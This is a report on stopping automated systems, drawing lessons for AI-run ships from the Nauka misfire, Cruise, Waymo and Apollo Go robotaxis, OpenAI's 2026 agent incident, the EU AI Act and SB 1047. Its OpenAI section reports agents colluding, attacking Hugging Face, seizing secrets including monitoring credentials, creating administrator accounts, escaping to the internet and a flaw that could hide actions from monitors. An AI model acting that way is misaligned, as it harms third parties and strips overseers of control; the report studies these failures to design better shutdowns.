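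Russia blamed a software error, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire* (2021) reported. In a television interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Nauka's Troubled Flight*, Sergei Krikalev, who was in charge of crewed programs at the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said Nauka's control system had restarted and behaved as if the module were still flying freely, which triggered a safety algorithm. *Space Station Incident Demands Independent Investigation* (2021) adds that the module was turning to line itself up before firing its main engines.

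Those actions might have been sensible for a module alone in space. But the software had the wrong information about its situation, and nothing in the module stopped it from acting on that information after a restart.

### Why nobody could switch it off

The station was out of range of Russia's ground stations when the firing began. *Space Station Incident Demands Independent Investigation* explains that Russia no longer had the tracking ships and relay satellites that once filled such gaps, and was slow to replace them. Nobody on the ground knew that Nauka was firing until NASA noticed the station turning. If Moscow couldn't receive data from the module, it presumably couldn't send a command to stop the firing either.

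Controllers did have ways to reach other parts of the station:

- **The crew** could see the thrusters firing and reported it. They could also have left within minutes in the two spacecraft docked at the station, but there is no sign that they had a control that would stop Nauka.
- **Houston** could detect the drift and prepare the station for other thrusters to fire, which has to be done carefully to avoid damage. It then handed control of the station's attitude to Moscow.
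- **Moscow** could fire the thrusters on Zvezda, an older Russian module, and on a Progress cargo ship docked at another port.

Commands were therefore reaching Zvezda and Progress while Nauka kept firing. The command route to the older parts of the station most likely did not yet extend to the new module, though this isn't clear from the published accounts.

The controllers couldn't stop Nauka's thrusters, so they fired Zvezda's to counter them. Zvezda's were not enough, because Nauka stuck out from the station and its thrusters had more leverage. A thruster's turning effect is its force multiplied by its distance from the point around which the station turns, so one thruster 20 metres out can cancel two equally strong ones 10 metres out. Controllers in Moscow then fired the thrusters on Progress as well.

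Nauka stopped firing after about 20 minutes, according to Strack's *Odyssey Engineers Play Key Role in ISS Recovery*, an account from a contractor whose staff worked on the recovery. It is unclear why it stopped. Zvezda's thrusters then returned the station to its proper attitude. The station was without attitude control for about 47 minutes in total, according to NASA figures in *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire* (2021).

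NASA first said that the station had tilted by 45 degrees. It had actually turned about 540 degrees, or one and a half revolutions, and ended upside down, as flight director Zebulon Scoville explained in an interview reported in EarthSky's *Nauka module mishap that sent ISS tumbling more severe than reported*. A NASA spokesperson told Gizmodo that the 45-degree figure dated from when the thrusters were still firing, and that later analysis confirmed the higher one.

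NASA maintains that the seven people on board were never in danger. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell told Gizmodo that losing attitude control risks breaking up the station. Both statements can be true, because McDowell was describing the general risk and NASA was describing this incident. But the outcome depended partly on when Nauka's thrusters stopped firing, and nobody has shown that the controllers made them stop.

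### A stop command has to reach every component

CosmoQuest's *Russia Plays Pinball With ISS and Scores TILT* (2021) reports that the spin also turned the station's dish away from the relay satellites, cutting contact with the ground for a total of eleven minutes. Any command to Nauka sent through that dish during that time would have failed. A ship that uses a directional satellite antenna could also lose contact if a faulty AI turned the ship sharply or cut the antenna's power. The means of stopping a system shouldn't depend on something that the system can disrupt.

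One requirement in NASA's standard would have helped. When an uncrewed spacecraft approaches a crewed one, the crew must at least be able to order it to hold, continue or break away (4.6.1). The standard counts docking as part of the approach until the hatch is open, and Nauka's hatch was still closed. It also treats everything attached to a crewed spacecraft as part of that spacecraft. The standard dates from two years after the incident and was written for NASA's missions, so this doesn't mean Roscosmos broke a rule. But it shows why a new component's stop control should stay connected until the rest of the system fully controls that component.

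The same gap could easily appear on a ship. Suppose the owner of the example ship adds a stern thruster during a refit, with its own controller that normally takes commands from the AI. The ship's off switch disconnects the AI from the rudder, the propulsion motors and the bow thrusters, but nobody extends it to the new thruster. A year later, the crew shut down the AI in a harbour. The thruster's controller restarts, receives no commands, and returns to the mode it uses at the quay, holding the stern in place. The officer at the wheel now has to turn the ship while the thruster pushes against the turn.

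The officer might overpower the thruster with the rudder and engines, as controllers in Moscow tried to do with Zvezda. But the rudder is weak at low speed, when the thruster works best. Somebody in the thruster room could stop the thruster by opening a breaker, but on a crewless ship the breaker would need its own remote control.

The owner could have prevented this by listing every component that can move the ship, cut its power or release an extinguishing agent. For each one, the list would show what can command it, how people can stop it if the AI or the shore link has failed, and what it does after a restart. The crew could then test the off switch with all the components running, because a test with the new thruster idle would have missed the fault. They could repeat the test after every refit or software update.

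Roscosmos already had a more permanent way to disable Nauka's thrusters. CosmoQuest describes a plan to fire explosive valves that would cut the thrusters off from the module's propellant tanks. After that, no software error could make the thrusters fire again. This suited a module that no longer needed to fly, but a ship still needs most of its machinery after its AI is shut down. The off switch should stop the stern thruster but leave the steering pumps running, controlled by the wheel.

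## Robotaxi fleets: withdrawing Cruise's cars in 2023 and later mass stalls

The Nauka fault was in a single module. When hundreds of vehicles run the same driving software, a fault in one is probably in all of them, and somebody has to decide whether to stop the whole fleet. There is no known case in shipping, but there have been several with robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver.

The robotaxi company Cruise kept its cars on the road for three weeks after one of them dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. Waymo's cars in San Francisco in 2025 and Baidu's in Wuhan in 2026 had the opposite problem, with large numbers stopping at the same time and blocking traffic.

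### The collision of 2 October 2023

Most of what outsiders know about the accident comes from Cruise (2024), a filing with California's utilities commission. It contains an engineering analysis by Exponent, a consultancy hired by Cruise, and an account of Cruise's conduct by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors.

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had. The Nissan's driver fled.

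Exponent thinks a human driver in the Cruise car's place would probably have hit her too. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, the last moment when braking could have prevented it. The car did not brake until 0.25 seconds before the impact, and slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Earlier braking might have made the impact less severe.

The car's behaviour after the impact is harder to defend.

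| Seconds after contact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The front bumper hits the pedestrian, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 | The traction control system reacts because she is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | One wheel has turned out of step with the others, which triggers an immediate stop |
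| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) during the second movement and reached 7.7 mph. In its suspension order, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave the same distance and a speed of 7 mph, and said the manoeuvre may have injured the woman further.

### A fallback manoeuvre based on a wrong diagnosis

Cruise's software estimated how severe a collision was and selected the car's response accordingly. The most severe collisions called for an emergency stop. After less severe ones, the car performed an "outermost lane stop", pulling over to the edge of the road, out of the traffic. This makes sense after a minor bump, because other vehicles may run into a car that stays in its lane.

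Two errors led to the wrong manoeuvre. First, the software located the impact using the woman's last known position, but the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, detected only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. Second, the car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.

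The software was wrong about where the woman was. Failing to recognise her as a pedestrian played no part in this choice, because after a collision the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a person.

The car's left-hand camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not track them. The car stopped only because of its wheel sensors, which did not depend on the software's model of the surroundings. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it could have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

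A more cautious design would keep the car still after any contact with a person until someone, or a separate sensor, had confirmed that nobody was underneath. Some cars would then block a lane after a harmless bump, but that seems worth accepting. Staying put also matches what Exponent expects of an attentive human driver, who would have felt the impact and got out to look.

A ship's AI could make a similar mistake. Suppose the example ship runs into the side of another vessel and its bow partly plugs the hole. If the AI classifies the impact as a glancing blow and backs away to clear water, the other vessel floods faster. After a collision, the AI should need a person's permission to move the ship, unless staying put is clearly more dangerous.

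### What the remote staff saw

Cruise had a Remote Assistance team in Arizona that monitored its cars and received the first report of any accident. Within seconds of a collision, the team got a computerised recording of the car's direction and path. In notes from Cruise's internal review, one operator described seeing the pedestrian on the car's bonnet and hearing bumps, and another said the car was already pulling over. The law firm Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator.

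Remote supervisors had no realistic chance of preventing the car's second movement. It began less than two seconds after the impact and was over within nine, whereas a takeover needed 20 seconds or more in the inland vessel experiments. A ship backing away from a collision would move more slowly, so an operator ashore might still be able to stop it.

The operators could have told the company what had happened, but there is no sign that anyone from Cruise asked them until 10 October. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos, some showing a trail of blood behind the car. He was told to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of uploading the files to the usual channel, and he believed this was to protect the woman's privacy.

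### Three weeks to stop the fleet

| Date and time | Event | Time since the collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 October, 2:14 a.m. | The full video from the car becomes available, but nobody is notified | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 3 October, 3:45 a.m. | Cruise's director of systems integrity tells colleagues that the car moved again | 6 hours 16 minutes |
| 3 October, 12:40 p.m. | Senior leaders meet and decide against grounding the fleet | 15 hours 11 minutes |
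| 13 October | The DMV receives the full video | 11 days |
| 24 October, 10:28 a.m. | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits | 21 days 13 hours |
| 7 November | The federal regulator receives the recall report | 36 days |

Cruise's engineering and safety teams understood the problem quickly. At the 12:40 meeting, they asked whether the company should stop running the cars until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify stopping, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an extremely rare event.

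He had some evidence for this, since it was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. But one injury in five million miles is also compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of nearly one per million miles. The fault could also have caused harm without a hit-and-run driver, because any frontal collision with a person that the software misclassified as a side impact could have led to the same manoeuvre.

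The dispute over disclosure took up much of the remaining time. Cruise met several public bodies on 3 October, and its staff planned to play the 45-second video and wait for questions, without pointing out the second movement. While preparing to meet the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, a Cruise lawyer called that movement the biggest issue, but her talking points said that Cruise had found no fault in the car's response.

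According to SFBay, the DMV said the footage it first saw ended with the hard braking, and it received the rest on 13 October after asking for it. Transport Topics reports that the DMV learned from NHTSA about the second movement.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video to the DMV, but a bad internet connection may have disrupted it. The firm found no evidence that anyone meant to mislead regulators. But it did not interview the regulators, and a forensic review could not establish which video the DMV had seen. City officials who watched the full video over a working connection that afternoon noticed the second movement and asked about it, so a regulator who had seen it clearly would probably have done the same.

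Cruise's dealings with the press were worse. Its staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after senior managers had learned that it had not.

The suspension came 21 and a half days after the collision. Cruise had found the problem and decided against a shutdown in less than a day. The DMV then went ten days without the full video and issued the suspension order eleven days after receiving it. A regulator that received the car's data directly could have avoided the ten-day wait. Flag states could ask to receive data directly from AI-run ships, so that they would not depend solely on the owner's presentation after an accident.

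### Permits and recalls

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate its service and to test cars without a driver. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. In the order on driverless testing, the DMV gave two reasons: the cars' behaviour was dangerous, and Cruise had hindered the department's evaluation by failing to disclose the second movement. To get that permit back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the accident and show that it had tested its changes. CalMatters (2023) reported that the utilities commission also suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers.

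These orders applied only in California. Cruise first announced a pause in San Francisco, according to InsideEVs. DeepLearning.AI's *Cruise Control* reports that the company then halted its robotaxis across the United States. Cruise made the nationwide decision itself.

The software recall record, *Cruise Llc*, covers 950 vehicles whose collision detection subsystem could make them try to pull over after a crash when they should not. Cruise sent new software over the air to its human-supervised test cars and had to repair the driverless cars before returning them to service.

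The permit suspension was faster because the DMV did not have to identify the faulty software first. The recall came two weeks later but reached every affected car in the country and specified a repair. A fleet of ships would need both measures. Because the ships may sail under several flags, the AI's developer would probably have to keep a list of those running the faulty version.

Cruise could also obey the order easily because its cars could be off the road within hours. An order to cease operations at once would make no sense for a ship in mid-ocean. A workable order would have to specify whether the crew should sail the ship to port under manual control and, if there was no crew, which fallback state the ship should enter and for how long.

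### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the outage began at about 1:09 p.m. and affected some 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road.

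Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car can usually cross on its own, but it sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff that it is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which may have prevented some cars from contacting the staff at all.

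Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or staff, but invented figures show how quickly a queue can grow. If 500 cars each sent one request an hour and each answer took two minutes, ten people could answer 300 requests in the first hour, leaving 200 waiting. The next car to ask would wait 40 minutes.

The number of cars that stopped is also uncertain. SFCTA says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) puts Waymo's fleet in the hundreds. If both are right, the larger figure must count stops, including repeat stops by the same car. At least one city official said the cars got in the way of emergency vehicles. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

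Waymo then suspended the service. It had its cars pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. On Sunday evening, more than a day after the power went out, the company announced that it was resuming rides, according to The Verge's *Waymo san francisco power outage*.

Waymo has since begun updating its whole fleet to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. This should reduce requests during the next power cut, but may not help much in a different kind of emergency. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

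### Apollo Go in Wuhan

The Wuhan stall came from the robotaxi system itself, not from a power cut. At around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had stopped in the road. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) put the number of stopped cars at more than 100 and called the stall the first mass shutdown of robotaxis reported in China.

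Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports of people staying inside for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, but 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a review published 100 days later, reports several rear-end collisions.

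Some passengers reached help much faster than others. One passenger, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), pressed the SOS button and reached customer service within seconds. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another said the system cut off every SOS call and that getting through took more than 20 telephone calls. Apollo Go's staff evidently could not cope with about 100 cars in trouble at once, though these may have been only a small part of the fleet. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, while the Los Angeles Times puts it in the hundreds.

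The cause is not firmly established. Police blamed a "system failure". 凤凰网 says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop in place as the least risky option. A lost connection would explain why so many stopped together, but not why others apparently kept going, unless only part of the fleet lost contact or was on the road. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not published the cause or its fixes.

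Recovery took far longer than in San Francisco. Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* on 23 July that robotaxi authorisations were back in force in China after a suspension of several months. By 3 August, about four months after the stall, people could again order Apollo Go cars in three of Wuhan's districts. The cars stayed on simpler suburban roads, and some users waited a long time without getting one.

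China has also drafted a mandatory national standard that addresses the suspected cause. According to 凤凰网, it would require a self-driving system to control the car sensibly when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, rather than leave the problem to remote staff.

### How far this applies to ships

A parked car stays where it is without using power. The danger comes from other vehicles, which may hit it or be unable to get past. A stopped ship drifts, so stopping whenever the software is unsure is much riskier in a narrow channel. In the open ocean, though, a ship may be able to drift for hours without getting in anyone's way, while a stopped car in a city is an obstacle almost at once.

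If a lost connection made the cars in Wuhan stall, the incident is a warning about the SAFEMASS study's proposal that every ship enter a fallback state when it loses its link to shore. A ship in a shipping lane or channel should first be able to continue, without help from shore, to a place where its fallback state will work. The authority lease needs the same precaution, so a separate controller has to be ready to take the ship there when the AI's permission expires.

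A single problem, such as jammed satellite navigation, could make many ships request help at once and overwhelm a shore centre, as a surge of requests overwhelmed Waymo's staff. Each ship therefore needs a default action for when nobody answers. It might slow down while it still has room to manoeuvre, and it should wait less time for an answer when it is near land.

A crewless ship would be much harder to retrieve than a stalled robotaxi. A person can walk up to the car and drive it away, but the ship needs a tug or a boarding party. Help may take days to arrive, and heavy weather may prevent boarding, so the ship's fallback state has to last until it can be retrieved.

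Fixed rules about whether to move failed in both cases. Cruise's car pulled over when it should have stayed still, and Apollo Go's cars stopped on a ring road instead of pulling over. The right choice depends on the surroundings, which the software may have misperceived. The example ship's simple fallback controller should therefore have its own depth sounder and position receiver, so that an error in the AI's perception doesn't also determine where the ship stops.

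## Stopping every copy of an AI: the OpenAI incident of July 2026 and two laws

An AI that runs only on servers is harder to find than a stalled robotaxi or a ship, so a company that wants to stop every copy must first work out where the copies are. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to do this in July 2026 after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent here is one running copy of an AI model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a command line.

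Two documents from August 2026 describe the incident. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. They spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. Their investigation did not cover the company's response, so the times at which it stopped things come only from OpenAI.

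### Tens of thousands of copies

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. From 8 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

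Copies of the same model tended to go wrong together. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. Their shared training probably explains part of this, but the agents also recruited one another. Copies that can't communicate, such as AIs on isolated ships, might be less likely to all make the same mistake.

### From the first alert to the last copy

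| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the test, and they decide it can continue |
| 5 July | A shared server has failed. Staff find that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
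| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and blocks new runs of the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23 July | Staff report that everything running on the research model's family has shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
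| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI could have stopped the test 22 days earlier than it did. The on-call staff who investigated the alert of 27 June already knew that agents were using a shared server to exchange messages, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the server failed, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand why those messages mattered, and testing resumed within two days. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

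The attack had ended before OpenAI stopped anything. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. It knew that an AI agent system had attacked it but not which model the system used (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

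OpenAI began stopping the test five hours and 34 minutes after the alert of 19 July. During that time, agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, some of which belonged to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. An AI that can log in to the system that monitors it may be able to interfere with the alarms that would prompt people to stop it. On the example ship, the AI should therefore have no credentials for the alarm system or for its own disconnect switch.

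### Why the list of copies kept growing

OpenAI began by ending every run of the test instead of stopping one model. Some of the agents causing trouble on 19 July ran on a different research model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. Ending every run stopped the agents on both models, while an order to stop only the main model would have missed some of them.

OpenAI then had to find copies doing other work. It saves versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and develops some of them further, so the research model had related versions. The shutdown reported on 23 July apparently did not cover everything, since there was another stop on 25 July. The checkpoint found on 29 July had little traffic, which presumably made it easy to overlook. OpenAI found the last known copy ten days after the alert.

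Ending the agents' runs also did not remove what they had made. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, including one that lasted more than seven hours after the stop began. On 19 July, agents running on the second model had used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. A ship's AI could similarly leave behind a course change scheduled for the next hour or a disabled pump. After shutting it down, the crew would need a list of the AI's standing orders or a single command to cancel them all.

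GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available to the public, although a small share of the attacking agents ran on it. OpenAI argues that the public version should be treated differently because it has safeguards that were off during the tests. The company's later experiments suggest that its usual instructions and software would have made such behaviour far less common, but it calls some of these results preliminary. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the incident and warned that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

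A shipping company could also lose track of copies of its AI, although it would know how many ships it had. The example ship might run the AI on a main computer and a standby. The remote operations centre might run another copy to predict the ship's movements, and the developer might keep older versions for testing. If the standby started automatically when the main computer stopped, a fleet stop that covered only the main computers would put the same faulty AI back in charge.

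OpenAI could stop all of its tests before knowing which agents were at fault, because nobody depended on the tests and the company lost only research time. Investigators then took weeks to identify those agents, and needed AI tools to read about 1,300 very long records. A fleet operator would also have to act before knowing the cause, but each ship it stopped would still need someone or something to control it.

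### Pausing and restarting the work

After the incident, OpenAI paused all runs of its most advanced models on research computers if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, it had also paused reinforcement learning, training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. When the post was published, the company's largest planned training run and much of the work on its next model, Astra, were still on hold.

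The August post set time limits for future incidents. Monitoring software should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. On 27 June, by contrast, the test had continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

The rule was tested on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the shutdown failure. Detection was faster than the August target,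 but the run stopped about two hours after the 30-minute limit. OpenAI needed a shutdown tested under realistic conditions and a second way to stop the run if the first failed, rather than better alarms.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the security upgrades made after July as insufficient. News of the pause came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites, so *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked the pause to those incidents. OpenAI later said that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it began on 20 September, the day the agents escaped.

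OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It told the public on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For three weeks, outsiders who relied on its announcements would have thought that training was still paused. A flag state that ordered a fleet stop would need to know about a restart before it happened.

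Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI has resumed training, but its models no longer have internet access during it. OpenAI had kept a few connections after July for purposes such as logging, and its own test agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified this.

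Condon reported in September that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. In late November, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) described staff at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic debating whether to stop training more advanced models. There was no general halt at that time, and OpenAI had released two new models the week before.

### A switch that every copy has to check

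In August, OpenAI was still developing a tool that could stop tests across the whole company. By November it had a broader system called Control Room, which The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes. It works like this:

1. Every research task gets its own identifier.
2. Before a model produces an answer, the software that runs it asks Control Room whether that task still has permission.
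3. If a person or an automatic monitor has stopped the task, Control Room refuses and the model produces nothing more.
4. If Control Room itself fails, every request is refused until it is working again. In November this applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software stores each permission briefly instead of requesting a new one for every answer, and OpenAI says it wants to reduce the delay to zero. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system, since the system can't refuse permission to a copy that never requests it. All these figures come from OpenAI, and Control Room has not had a publicly reported emergency.

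Control Room resembles an authority lease, because a copy that nobody has authorised stops by default. People don't have to find every copy during an emergency, as long as each one was connected to the system beforehand. The switch won't stop a copy that somebody forgot to connect, so the checks for unregistered models matter as much as the switch.

Refusing every request when the system fails is sensible in a research centre, where a model that stops responding does no harm. On the example ship, ordinary gaps in satellite coverage could easily last more than 35 seconds, so the AI's permission would have to last longer or come from a device on board.

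### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a label the Act gives to certain uses of AI, such as some safety components of regulated products. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". These requirements apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate.

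Article 14 suits ships better than a plain demand for an off switch because it mentions a safe state. But its wording requires the AI system, rather than the ship, to halt safely. An AI could close its files and shut down properly, without handing over any orders, while the ship headed for a sandbank. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health and safety, so a sensible reading would include the effects on whatever the AI controls, but the text leaves that to interpretation.

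It also concerns the people overseeing a particular system in use, so a captain who could stop the AI on one ship would satisfy it, even if nobody could stop the copies on the other eleven. Article 20 comes closer to requiring a fleet-wide stop. The provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. But Article 20 does not require the provider to build and test a way to disable every copy in advance.

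Neither article applies directly to a ship's AI, as far as the Act's categories go. There are three routes by which it might have:

- **Marine equipment.** Annex I, Section B of the Act lists the EU's directive on marine equipment, which covers items such as autopilots and fire detectors that flag states must approve under international conventions. For AI that is high-risk because of a law in Section B, most of the Act does not apply, including Articles 14 and 20. Instead, Article 105 tells the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment.
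- **Sensitive uses.** Annex III lists uses of AI that count as high-risk whatever product they are in. It includes safety components for managing road traffic, and for supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not include running a ship.
- **Machinery.** EU machinery law excludes seagoing vessels, so a ship's AI can't easily come under the Act that way.

The marine equipment directive could still matter, because manufacturers would have to meet any requirement for a safe halt that the Commission wrote into the standard for an autopilot. But "take into account" is weaker than "apply", and the directive covers equipment through lists of individual items. A ship-wide AI that sends commands to the autopilot, the generators and the fire pumps may not be on any list. The MASS Code's override provisions are therefore closer than Article 14 to what a shipowner will face.

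Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. After those dates, Article 14 will still not directly bind marine equipment, because the exclusion for Section B does not depend on them.

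### California's "full shutdown"

California nearly required developers to be able to stop all the copies of an AI under their control. State senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train, and some expensive modifications of them. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown".

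The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself if the developer controlled it, and all derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies with limited further training, and copies combined with other software. Whether the duty covered a particular copy would have depended mainly on who controlled it.

| Copy of a covered model | Would the developer have had to be able to stop it? |
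| --- | --- |
| In training at the developer | Yes |
| In an internal test, like OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Yes |
| Answering customers on the developer's servers | Yes |
| Downloaded by someone else after an open release | No |
| Stolen and running on a thief's computer | No, once the developer had lost control of it |
| Licensed to a shipowner and installed on board | Only if the developer kept control of it |

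OpenAI's research model was probably large enough for the bill to cover, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company has not published the model's training cost. If the model was covered, the checkpoint found on 29 July would have counted too. The bill's only deadline was "promptly", so lawyers could have argued over whether ten days was prompt.

SB 1047 would also have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Unlike Article 14, it did not require the developer to leave anything in a safe state. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose loss would seriously affect security, the economy, health or safety in California, and a single cargo ship would rarely qualify. A developer could have met the requirement by considering the state's power grid and ports, and then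 switched off an AI on a hundred ships while some of them were in narrow channels.

### The dispute over the bill

Supporters of SB 1047, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that developers of the most powerful models should take basic precautions against catastrophes. The best argument for the shutdown duty is that a company can't build a reliable stop during an emergency. OpenAI's experience supports this, since it lacked a company-wide tool in July and had one by November. That timeline also suggests that the cost would have been manageable for a company of its size. Smaller developers might have found it harder, though few could afford a $100 million training run.

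OpenAI's automatic shutdown did not work when it was needed in September, which is a reason to doubt that a legal duty would have been enough. SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits from 2026. These might have exposed the fault if the auditors had tried the shutdown on a running model, but not if they had only checked that a shutdown procedure existed.

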